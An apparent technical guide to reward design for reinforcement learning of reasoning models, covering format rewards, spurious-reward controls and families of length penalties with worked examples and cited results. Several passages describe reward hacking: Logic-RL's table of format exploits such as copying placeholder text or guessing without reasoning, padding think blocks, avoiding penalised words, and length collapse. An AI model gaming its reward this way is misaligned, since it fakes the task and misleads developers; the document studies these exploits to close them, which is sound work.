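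*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen. Its prompts asked the model to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a final line, but the "problem" was a string of random tokens. Coin-toss rewards on these prompts raised an intermediate version of OLMo-2 from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent on held-out questions. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. So the gain seems to depend more on what a particular checkpoint can do and what the prompt elicits than on the model's family.

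*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a control. If a reward includes format, the natural control is a short training run that rewards format alone, and a developer can also test the untrained model with a good prompt. Only a gain beyond both results is evidence that the rest of the reward taught the model something.

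### Why format comes first and then stops teaching

Format is much easier to learn than mathematics because the same answer box works for every problem, even though the solutions differ. Nearly every early group therefore contains examples of both good and bad format to learn from.

The format term cancels out in any group where all eight rollouts are valid, and such groups soon become more common. If the 87.3 percent format rate from MATH-500 held for the training problems, they would make up 34 percent of groups at the start. At a format rate of 96.3 percent, they would make up 74 percent. Most of the other groups would contain a single malformed output. With format as the only reward, that output gets an advantage of −2.475 and the other seven get +0.354 each, whether their answers are right or wrong.

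Whatever else those seven outputs have in common also becomes more likely, and the format reward cannot undo this later. Shao and colleagues found that code reasoning became much more frequent under both the format reward and the correctness reward. It then gradually declined under the correctness reward, as the model got better at solving problems in prose, but stayed high under the format reward, since a boxed answer received the same reward with or without Python.

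### When the format is too hard

A base model that follows instructions poorly faces the opposite problem. Zeng and colleagues compared a correctness-only reward with one that also gave −1 to any output that lacked the required format, such as a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the penalty, with its outputs growing rapidly while its accuracy stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter.

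Suppose, for example, that two of eight rollouts have the right answer outside a box, five have a wrong answer outside a box, and one has a wrong answer inside a box. If every unboxed output gets −1 and the boxed wrong answer gets 0, the boxed answer has an advantage of +2.475 and the two correct ones have −0.354 each. If the reward depends only on correctness and the extractor can read answers without a box, the correct ones have +1.620 each and the rest have −0.540.

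Zeng and colleagues instead dropped the format penalty and gave weaker models simpler prompts. With that recipe, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over six test sets rose from 10.6 to 22.0 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 40.3 to 55.2. They also tried fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning, to teach it to follow instructions. This raised its accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning but lowered the accuracy it eventually reached, and more fine-tuning lowered it further. The worked solutions taught a style of solution as well as a layout, so the result doesn't rule out a brief warm-up on layout alone. They tested only one harsh penalty, so their evidence doesn't cover partial credit or a milder penalty.

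*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) similarly gives a reward of 1 if the text inside the answer tags matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no extra reward for format. With a suitable prompt, the base model used the tags often enough to learn the format quickly from the answer reward alone.

### Tag exploits and their remedies

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept a strict format reward and focused on closing its loopholes. They trained a 7B Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Correct format earned 1 and incorrect format −1. A fully correct answer earned 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2.

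Early versions of the format rule let through seven kinds of bad output. Xie and colleagues tightened the rule each time and call the result "nearly unhackable", but they give no counts from before and after each change. The last column therefore goes by what each remedy can detect:

| Exploit | Remedy | Can the remedy catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the think block | Require each tag exactly once, and put the opening think tag in the prompt | Yes, unless the block is there but empty |
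| Returning to thinking after the answer | Require the tags in order | Yes, if the model opens a second think block |
| Reasoning inside the answer block | Require an answer the extractor can read | Only if the extractor rejects extra text |
| Giving the right answer in an unreadable form | The same, with −2 for failure | Yes |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Require a readable conclusion | Partly, since readability is hard to code |
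| Guessing repeatedly without reasoning | Require genuine reasoning | Not by checking tags |
| Repeating the question, or writing "thinking process here" | Require genuine reasoning | Only for phrases on a list |

The last exploit closely echoes the prompt, which used the words "reasoning process here" as a placeholder for the model's reasoning. A model can meet the tag requirement by copying that example. Leaving placeholder text out of the prompt is an easy precaution.

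Xie and colleagues don't explain how their code recognises genuine reasoning. Much of the protection against empty reasoning may have come from the puzzles, which are hard to guess. A blind guess is right one time in eight with three characters and one time in 128 with seven. Including the reward for correct format, blind guessing averages about −0.06 on the smallest puzzles and −0.47 on the largest, compared with 3 for a solved puzzle. The trained model did reason at length, with outputs growing from about 500 to 2,000 tokens and average accuracy rising from 19 to 89 percent. On a yes-or-no task, the same tag rules would protect much less, because a model could leave the think block empty and still guess right half the time.

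Xie and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it kept producing Python code blocks that broke their format. The code blocks persisted after they removed the system prompt and penalised certain markdown styles, so they chose a different starting model.

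## Choosing and writing a length term

A length term is any part of the reward that depends on how much the model writes. Developers usually add one to reduce the compute used for long reasoning, and sometimes to keep outputs within the limit set for training. A short training run on correctness alone is worth doing first, because it can also shorten outputs. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, saw this in models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had never been through reinforcement learning.

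Most published length terms belong to one of five families, which can treat the same output in opposite ways. To compare them, take a group of four rollouts for one maths problem:

- a correct answer of 400 tokens
- a correct answer of 1,200 tokens
- a wrong answer of 300 tokens
- a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens

### A hard cap on generation

Every training run has a maximum output length, so the simplest length term is a lower maximum. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set it well below what their models normally used and discarded everything past it before scoring:

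```
reward = 1   if the first L tokens contain a correct answer
       = 0   otherwise
```

With the cap L set to 1,000 tokens, the 1,200-token answer fails because its conclusion is cut off, and only the 400-token answer is rewarded. A correct answer of 999 tokens would score just as well, so the cap gives no incentive to shorten outputs that already fit within it.

Hou and colleagues trained on 2,470 competition problems with 16 rollouts each, and stated the limit in the prompt. They either imposed a cap of 2,000 tokens at once or lowered it in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. Before each new stage they looked for checkpoints that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on older AIME problems, and continued from the one with the shortest outputs. These are the averages over four maths test sets:

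| Model | Before | Cap of 2,000 at once | Cap lowered in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The first model kept its accuracy while using 65 percent fewer tokens. It had never been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary gains from training on correctness may have hidden a loss of accuracy from the cap. The other two models had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy, especially on the hardest problems. With the staged cap, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 78.8 to 72.5 percent.

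The trained models also went well past 2,000 tokens when the test allowed it. QwQ-32B, for example, averaged 7,631 tokens on AIME 2024. Training under a cap makes a model more concise, but only a limit enforced at inference guarantees a maximum length.

A hard cap suits a developer who wants shorter outputs without tuning a formula, since L is the only setting. However, an L that is too low can cut off most of the correct answers when training begins. One precaution is to lower the cap in stages, as *ThinkPrune* does. Another is to measure output lengths first. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), which compares length-control methods, chose its limit this way, setting it at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10 percent of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training.

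A cap on response length during training shortens answers even if the developer only meant to save memory. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training within a 4,096-token limit shortened answers without an explicit length term, and generally kept or improved accuracy. Adding a length penalty shortened them further at similar accuracy.

### A soft penalty near the cap

Under a hard cap, one extra token can turn a full reward into nothing. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this adds noise, because it punishes sound reasoning purely for its length. Its alternative increases the penalty gradually over a zone just below the limit:

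```
length term = 0                                       if length ≤ L_max − L_cache
            = ((L_max − L_cache) − length) / L_cache   inside the zone
            = −1                                      if length > L_max
```

*DAPO* sets L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache, the width of the zone, to 4,096. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,432. *DAPO* adds it to a correctness reward of 1 or −1, so a correct answer that ends just before L_max scores about 0, one point above a short wrong answer.

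With those settings, none of the four example rollouts would lose any reward. If the zone instead ran from 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, their length terms would be 0, −0.4, 0 and −1.

Hugging Face's TRL library includes this penalty as get_soft_overlong_punishment. With a maximum of 100 tokens and a zone of 20, a 90-token completion scores −0.5. The second parameter, soft_punish_cache, is the width of the zone, so a larger value makes the penalty start earlier. The documentation misleadingly describes it as a minimum completion length.

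The evidence for the soft penalty concerns accuracy. *DAPO* started from plain GRPO, which reached 30 percent on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, and added one change at a time. Leaving truncated rollouts out of the update raised accuracy to 36 percent. A change to GRPO's clipping then raised it to 38 percent, and the soft penalty raised it to 41 percent. The penalty's three-point gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

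*DAPO* claims no token savings from the penalty, and there is no reason to expect any below the zone. The penalty is a good choice when long reasoning is welcome but the model has to finish before the limit.

### A penalty relative to the group

Any fixed threshold is too loose for easy problems or too tight for hard ones. Comparing each rollout with others for the same prompt avoids this, because a hard problem makes the whole group longer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used such a term for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it like this, with a weight β:

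```
λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

length term = λ            if correct
            = min(0, λ)    if wrong

reward = correctness + β × length term
```

In the example, the shortest rollout is 300 tokens and the longest is 2,000. For the 400-token correct answer, λ is 0.5 − 100/1,700, or +0.44. The four length terms are +0.44, −0.03, 0 and −0.50. The 300-token answer would have received +0.50 if it were correct, but its term is 0 because the formula never rewards a wrong answer for being short.

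One very long output can almost stop this term from distinguishing between the others by length. If the 2,000-token answer had been 20,000 tokens long, the two correct answers would get +0.49 and +0.45, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.47 to 0.04.

Arora and Zanette avoid that problem by comparing correct answers only with other correct answers. They standardise each length and pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

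```
z = (length − mean length of correct answers) / std of their lengths

reward = 1 − α × sigmoid(z)    if correct
       = 0                     if wrong
```

The two correct answers average 800 tokens with a standard deviation of 400 (dividing by the number of answers), so z is −1 for the shorter and +1 for the longer. The sigmoid gives 0.27 and 0.73, so at α = 0.2 the rewards are 0.946 and 0.854. As long as α is below 1, even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

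Neither formula accounts for the absolute size of the differences in length. With only two correct answers, Arora and Zanette's z is always −1 and +1, whether the lengths are 400 and 1,200 or 400 and 410. Kimi's λ likewise always runs from +0.5 to −0.5. A developer who doesn't care about a ten-token difference could set a minimum for the denominator.

Arora and Zanette also changed how the advantage is calculated. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even a small length penalty, as in the earlier example of a 0.01 deduction. When they kept the division, outputs shortened very quickly and accuracy fell sharply. They therefore subtract the average reward of the other rollouts and don't divide. In the four-rollout example, this gives advantages of +0.66, +0.54, −0.60 and −0.60.

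After 100 training steps with α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2,800 tokens per problem on MATH-500 instead of 4,000 and lost about 1 percent in accuracy. With α = 0.2, it used about 9,000 tokens on AIME 2024 instead of 14,000 and lost about 2 percent. The model trained with α = 0.2 used 77 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 22 percent fewer on AIME 2024 than a model trained the same way without a length term. A group-relative penalty should produce this larger reduction on easy problems.

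Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with Kimi's formula on competition maths, then measured their reasoning on seven prediction and decision tasks, such as judging from a patient's records whether the patient has diabetes. The reasoning was 65 percent shorter in the 8B model and 75 percent shorter in the 4B model, so the effect carried over to very different questions. These figures don't measure whether the shorter reasoning still explains the answers. A group-relative penalty is a sensible default when problems vary widely in difficulty and the aim is to reduce total token use.

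### A target length in the prompt

The developer may not know how long an answer should be, because that depends on what each user is willing to pay for. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the budget in the prompt with an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens", and rewarded the model for meeting it:

```
L1-Exact:  reward = correctness − α × |target − length|

L1-Max:    reward = correctness × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)
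```

The clip function limits its first argument to between 0 and 1. For L1-Exact, Aggarwal and Welleck drew targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer that hits the target exactly.

With a target of 1,000 tokens, L1-Exact gives the four rollouts 0.82, 0.94, −0.21 and −0.30. The 1,200-token correct answer scores higher than the 400-token one because it is closer to the target. L1-Max reverses that order with the same α, giving the 400-token answer 0.68, the 1,200-token answer 0.44, and the wrong answers 0. It treats the target as a budget and rewards correct answers more for using fewer tokens. A correct answer still earns some reward until it is 1,667 tokens over the target.

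Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview for 700 steps with L1-Exact, then for 120 more with L1-Max. The average output length was within about 3 percent of the target on maths, but 20 to 40 percent off on other subjects. They calculate the error from the average output length, so overshoots and undershoots cancel, and individual outputs may miss the target by much more.

L1-Exact was about 1 percent less accurate than the same model trained under a 4,000-token limit with no length term. L1-Max matched that model, sometimes with half the tokens that L1-Exact used. At around 750 tokens per answer, L1-Max averaged 46.2 percent on four maths tests and L1-Exact averaged 41.2 percent. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that cuts off or prolongs the reasoning of an untrained model.

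Training with an exact length target first and a maximum second has also worked in a larger system. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model for about 300 steps on L1-Exact to teach it to follow a budget, then for about 100 on L1-Max to cut tokens it didn't need. Naver used only five targets, doubling from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, so that the model would learn faster.

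This family is the best choice when users need to set the length themselves. For a fixed budget, it adds complexity with little benefit. Its exact form also rewards padding if developers set targets longer than the problems need.

### Longer attempts when the answer is wrong

The families so far never reward a wrong answer simply for being longer. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted a model to think longer when it was failing and to be brief when it was succeeding. Their cosine reward follows three rules. Correct answers score above wrong ones, short correct answers score above long correct ones, and long wrong answers score above short wrong ones. Half a cosine wave joins the score at zero length, r0, to the score at the maximum length, rL:

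```
curve(r0, rL) = rL + (r0 − rL) × (1 + cos(π × length / L_max)) / 2

reward = curve(r0_correct, rL_correct)   if correct
       = curve(r0_wrong, rL_wrong)       if wrong
       = a separate penalty              if length reaches L_max
```

As a hypothetical example, suppose L_max is 4,000 and, as length increases to that limit, the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5 while the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to 0. The four rollouts then get 0.99, 0.90, −0.99 and −0.50. The wrong 2,000-token answer is penalized about half as much as the wrong 300-token one.

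Yeo and colleagues designed this reward to control length because, when they trained two models on correctness alone, the reasoning in both grew until it hit the 16,000-token limit. Outputs no longer finished, and accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. With the cosine reward, length and accuracy were much steadier, and the trained Llama model did better on later tests. The published comparison is about stability and doesn't show that the reward saves tokens.

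The four end values strongly affect output length. When Yeo and colleagues let the reward for correct answers rise with length, outputs grew explosively. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made outputs longer. They interpret this as a kind of risk aversion, in which the model learns to be more confident in an answer before giving it.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) used the same reward for medical reasoning and reports that responses gradually grew longer, which it interprets as a sign of more thorough reasoning. Length alone can't show that, because the reward scores longer wrong answers higher regardless of content, and Yeo and colleagues eventually had to add a penalty for repetition. The cosine reward is worth considering for a model that stops reasoning too early on hard problems, but it's a poor choice for one whose responses are already too long.

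### The same group under every rule

The table applies GRPO's advantage formula to all the rewards, including those originally used with another algorithm. The settings are the same as above, with β = 1 for Kimi's formula.

| Length term | Correct, 400 | Correct, 1,200 | Wrong, 300 | Wrong, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Hard cap at 1,000 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
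| Soft penalty from 1,000 to 1,500 | +0.97 | +0.68 | −0.46 | −1.18 |
| Kimi k1.5 | +1.09 | +0.56 | −0.54 | −1.10 |
| Sigmoid among correct answers | +0.95 | +0.78 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| L1-Exact, target 1,000 | +0.77 | +0.95 | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| L1-Max, target 1,000 | +1.18 | +0.47 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Cosine | +0.89 | +0.80 | −1.09 | −0.60 |

Only the hard cap makes a correct answer less likely. The other length terms change how strongly training reinforces each correct answer, and the cosine reward changes it least with these settings.

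### Whether to penalise wrong answers

The families differ more on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong, with the same lengths as before. Under a hard cap, the sigmoid or L1-Max, every reward is 0, so the rewards provide no training signal. Under Kimi's formula, the 2,000-token attempt has an advantage of −1.50 and the other three have positive advantages, so training favours shorter attempts. Under the cosine reward, the 2,000-token attempt's advantage is +1.38.

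Penalising long wrong answers is reasonable if they are mostly loops and rambling, but the hardest problems may need long attempts before any succeed. Applying the length term only to correct answers is the safer default, because it doesn't discourage long attempts at problems the model hasn't solved yet.

Abnormally long outputs may still need a separate penalty. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that about 10 percent of their model's outputs were abnormally long because of repetition. They gave outputs over the length limit a reward of −1 and ordinary wrong answers a reward of 0. As with a missing tag, one overlong output in a group of wrong answers gives the others a positive advantage. Tan and colleagues therefore then limited the advantages so that a wrong answer never gets a positive one and a correct answer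 never gets a negative one.

### What to count

Tokens are the natural unit when the concern is compute. The TRL penalty takes the list of token IDs, which avoids any mismatch from converting text back into tokens. A word count is easier to explain in a prompt, but it's a bad measure of mathematics or code, where a long expression may contain no spaces. Either count should leave out padding and any text that a tool inserted.

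Developers also have to decide which part of the output to count. Hou and colleagues apply their cap to the reasoning and the answer together, so a response that reaches the cap while still reasoning gets no reward. If the length term counts only the text inside the think tags, the model can shorten that text by moving its reasoning into the answer.

On open-ended tasks, where a judge model scores the answer, the answer may be the part that grows. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, a different team from the one behind *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained Qwen3 base models on a mixture of maths, science and everyday requests. On the everyday requests, the answers became needlessly long, and the model did little real reasoning. The researchers added two penalties for those requests only:

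```
gap = answer length − reasoning length

gap penalty    = 0                          if gap ≤ 512
               = (512 − gap) / 1,536        if 512 < gap ≤ 2,048
               = −1                         if gap > 2,048

answer penalty = 0                          if answer ≤ 1,024 tokens
               = −0.00025 × answer length   if 1,024 < answer ≤ 4,096
               = −1                         if answer > 4,096
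```

The gap penalty applies *DAPO*'s formula to the difference between two lengths. Both penalties count double in the total, which also includes a judge's score between −5 and 5.

For a 2,000-token answer after 500 tokens of reasoning, the penalty is 0.64 for the 1,500-token gap and 0.50 for the answer's length. Their sum is doubled, giving a total of −2.29. If the model writes 1,000 more tokens of reasoning without changing the answer, the gap penalty disappears and the total rises to −1.00. This rewards reasoning before a long answer, as the researchers intended, but filling the think block with any text would bring the same 1.29-point gain. The answer penalty also jumps from 0 at 1,024 tokens to 0.26 at 1,025.

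Some developers count signs of wasted reasoning instead of measuring its length. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that reduces a correct answer's reward for each word that often marks second thoughts, such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, maths outputs averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The density fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21 per thousand characters, which suggests that the outputs also became much shorter. A word list is easy to apply, but the model can learn to avoid the listed words while still repeating the same reasoning.

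Tan and colleagues locate the waste more directly, using a second language model to find the sentence where the correct answer first appears. Tokens after that point get a smaller share of the advantage if they contain signs of repeated checking or fresh starts. This method doesn't penalize the reasoning that led to the answer, but it requires running a 7-billion-parameter grader throughout training.

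### How strong to make it

The weight of a length term depends on its unit. A simple linear penalty shows how easily it can go wrong:

```
reward = 1 − γ × length   if correct
       = 0                if wrong
```

With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong one, and a longer correct answer scores below 0. The smallest model in *ThinkPrune* averaged 15,484 tokens on AIME 2024 before training, so this penalty could score some of its correct answers there below wrong ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also warns that too high a coefficient can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero. A bounded term such as the sigmoid prevents this.

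A bounded term can still be too strong for the model to adapt to. Arora and Zanette tried α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values saved more tokens but reduced accuracy more, and at 0.4 outputs shortened so quickly that accuracy dropped noticeably further. Each of their runs took about 20 hours, so it is practical to find the limit by starting at 0.05 or 0.1 and raising α while accuracy holds.

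Several later methods vary the strength with difficulty, using the share of correct rollouts as a measure of how easy a problem is. Tan and colleagues multiply the standardised length of a correct answer by

```
−α × (1 − e^(−α × number of correct answers in the group))
```

With the paper's α of 0.2 and eight rollouts, the multiplier is −0.07 when two answers are correct and −0.16 when all eight are. The penalty is therefore more than twice as strong on a problem the model solves in every rollout as on one it solves in only two.

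The length term can also change during training. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues against a fixed penalty. Let Acc(L) be accuracy at length L, rising until it levels off at some length L*. The reward Acc(L) − λL is highest where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. Beyond L* another token adds nothing, so for any λ above zero the length that maximizes reward is shorter than L*, and some accuracy is lost. The paper proposes starting with a bonus for length and gradually turning it into a penalty.

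The argument is sound, but it applies to the proposed schedule too, because the schedule also ends with a positive penalty. If a schedule helps, it must be because the model found better solutions during the early, generous phase. Delaying the penalty is also a precaution against length collapse, in which outputs shrink too far too early. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of Light-R1 took another precaution by limiting how much a correct answer could earn for being short.

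### How the methods compare

Comparing savings across papers is risky because the papers start from different models and allow different maximum lengths. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trained the same two 1.5-billion-parameter models with several methods on the same data. Their own method responds to a fault they found in the linear penalty. GRPO compares each correct answer with the average of the whole group, including wrong answers, which have no length penalty. In the example, the correct answers average 800 tokens, but half the group is wrong, so each correct answer is in effect compared with a length of 400 tokens.

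At γ = 0.0001, before any division by the standard deviation, the two correct answers have advantages of 0.50 and 0.42. Comparing their lengths only with each other would give 0.54 and 0.46. The gap between them stays at 0.08 either way, but both correct answers lose ground to the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues therefore calculate two separate advantages and subtract one from the other:

```
advantage = correctness advantage − β × length advantage

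length advantage = share correct × (sigmoid(z) − average sigmoid(z) of the other correct answers)
```

Wrong answers have no length advantage, and z is the same standardised length that Arora and Zanette use. If a quarter of the group is correct, length counts a quarter as much as it does when the whole group is. These are the averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025:

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview |
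|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0%, 6,612 tokens | 72.5%, 4,522 tokens |
| Correctness only | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens | 72.5%, 4,182 tokens |
| Linear penalty | 64.6%, 4,747 tokens | 68.3%, 2,981 tokens |
| Hard cap at 4,000 | 66.7%, 4,590 tokens | 72.1%, 3,824 tokens |
| Peng and colleagues | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens | 72.2%, 3,095 tokens |

The second row, training on correctness alone, is the most important baseline for judging the others. On the first model, the hard cap scores 1.7 points higher than no training but 1.4 points lower than correctness-only training. Peng and colleagues' method differs from correctness-only training on both models by what is probably noise, and it uses 19 percent fewer tokens on the first and 26 percent fewer on the second.

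The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, which consists of grade-school problems. DeepScaleR's answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9 to 77.2 percent. Peng and colleagues' method used 672 tokens on the same test without reducing accuracy.

Tan and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter model look similar. On average over four maths tests, plain GRPO scored 71.3 percent and used 7,263 tokens, while their method scored 71.1 percent and used 4,656. But on AIME 2024, their method scored 2.3 points lower than GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.1 points lower on average and used 30 percent fewer tokens.

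Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared a hard cap, L1-Exact and Kimi's formula on newer models. On Qwen3-8B, the cap shortened reasoning by 42 percent and Kimi's formula by 65 percent. On Olmo3-7B, the cap shortened it by 29 percent and L1-Exact by around 70 percent. The ordering makes sense, since a cap doesn't affect outputs that are already under the limit, while a relative penalty always penalizes the longer outputs in a group.

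These results suggest that a length term can cut token use by a fifth to a third with almost no loss of accuracy, provided it compares correct answers with each other and is weaker on hard problems. Larger cuts usually lower accuracy somewhat on the hardest tests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The one larger model with before-and-after figures, QwQ-32B, lost about three points when the cap halved the length of its outputs.

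## How length terms go wrong

A length term can reduce token use and still make the model worse. Some formulas conflict with how GRPO compares rollouts. Others work as intended on the training problems, but the model learns to satisfy them through shortcuts, such as skipping a check or listing every plausible answer. Length can also drift when the reward does not depend on it.

### Penalties that weaken correct answers

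Peng and colleagues trace the accuracy lost under the linear penalty, 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, to two faults. The first is the low baseline that wrong answers create, which they call dilution of the length baseline. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, and those n average L tokens, a correct answer's advantage before any division by the standard deviation is

```
(1 − n/G) − γ × (length − n/G × L)
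```

When a quarter of the group is correct, the formula compares the length of each correct answer with a quarter of the average correct answer's length. The second fault, difficulty-penalty mismatch, comes from using the same γ for every problem. Hard problems need longer solutions, so the same γ penalizes correct answers more on those problems.

Suppose eight rollouts for a hard problem include two correct answers, of 6,000 and 9,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001:

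| Reward | Correct, 6,000 | Correct, 9,000 | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.62 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Linear penalty | +2.40 | +0.27 | −0.44 |
| Peng and colleagues' repair, β = 0.2 | +0.88 | +0.83 | −0.29 |

The linear penalty leaves the longer correct answer with a ninth of the shorter one's advantage, although correct answers of any length are scarce here. The repair, with its separate length baseline for correct answers and its weighting by the share correct, gives the longer answer 95 percent of the shorter one's advantage. (The last row leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so all its numbers are smaller.)

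Peng and colleagues tested each half of the repair by removing it. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| Full repair | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| Without the weighting by difficulty | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |
| Without the separate length baseline | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |

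The weighting seems to protect accuracy on hard problems. The separate baseline mainly saves tokens, which is odd if dilution does harm by punishing correct answers too much. The accuracy differences are also small. On a 30-problem test, 4.6 points is between one and two problems. When the researchers varied β in another experiment, their best result on AIME 2025 was 24.9 percent.

Their account fits the results on easy problems less well. It implies that a fixed penalty will be too weak there, but on GSM8K, the easiest test, training with the linear penalty scored 9.0 points lower than training on correctness alone, compared with 1.7 points lower on AIME 2025. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains this, since all-correct groups are common on easy problems.

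Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found a similar skew in Arora and Zanette's reward, which divides each length by the spread of lengths in the group. On an easy problem the answers are nearly equal in length, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. On a hard problem the lengths vary widely, and the same few tokens hardly matter. After 800 training steps with α = 0.2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.5 percent on MATH-500, compared with 87.2 percent for plain GRPO. On AIME 2024 the two were level. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the length-penalized model wrote one garbled line of working and answered −2i. (The right answer is −2 + 7i.)

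Arora and Zanette reported much smaller losses, but they trained for 100 steps and had removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues used the standard GRPO advantage, so their result may be due more to combining the reward with that advantage than to the reward itself.

### When the reasoning disappears

In some runs the model stops reasoning almost entirely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, distinguish two forms of this failure. In length collapse, outputs shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising. In training collapse, length and reward fall together. They saw length collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the cosine reward, and training collapse when they trained it with ALP, a penalty that adapts to a problem's difficulty.

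These are averages over four maths tests and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3%, 745 tokens | 15.9%, 697 tokens |
| Cosine | 33.7%, 463 tokens | 9.5%, 9 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5 | 35.9%, 424 tokens | 13.3%, 98 tokens |
| Conciseness reward (below) | 42.5%, 597 tokens | 16.4%, 425 tokens |

Nine tokens leave room for little more than a boxed answer. The Llama model still scored 25.8 percent on GPQA, about what random guessing would score with four options, but its score on MATH-500 fell from 28.8 to 10.0 percent. The reward can rise during such a collapse because a correct guess in nine tokens receives nearly the maximum. Dropping the reasoning raises the reward on problems the model can guess or recall, and the model then presumably starts dropping it on problems that need reasoning.

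Training collapse can reinforce itself when the length term also applies to wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, training favours the shorter ones. Shorter attempts are less often correct, so all-wrong groups become more common. Li and colleagues left Kimi's formula out of their comparison because their run with it collapsed. They blame the length term, which the model can satisfy without solving anything. But in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' runs with the same formula, the reasoning became much shorter without disappearing.

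Wang and colleagues propose two changes. The first replaces the token count with a trained conciseness reward model. To build its training data, they had one large model write a concise and a redundant version of DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions. A second large model scored each version from 0.1 to 1 for repetition, irrelevant steps and wasted tokens. They kept the pairs whose scores matched the intended styles, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 66,000 examples.

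The second change pays the conciseness score c only when the answer is correct:

```
reward = correctness × (1 + α × c × (s + d))

s = e^(−step / total steps)       falls from 1 to 0.37 during training
d = e^(share of group correct)    rises from 1 on hard problems to 2.72 on easy ones
```

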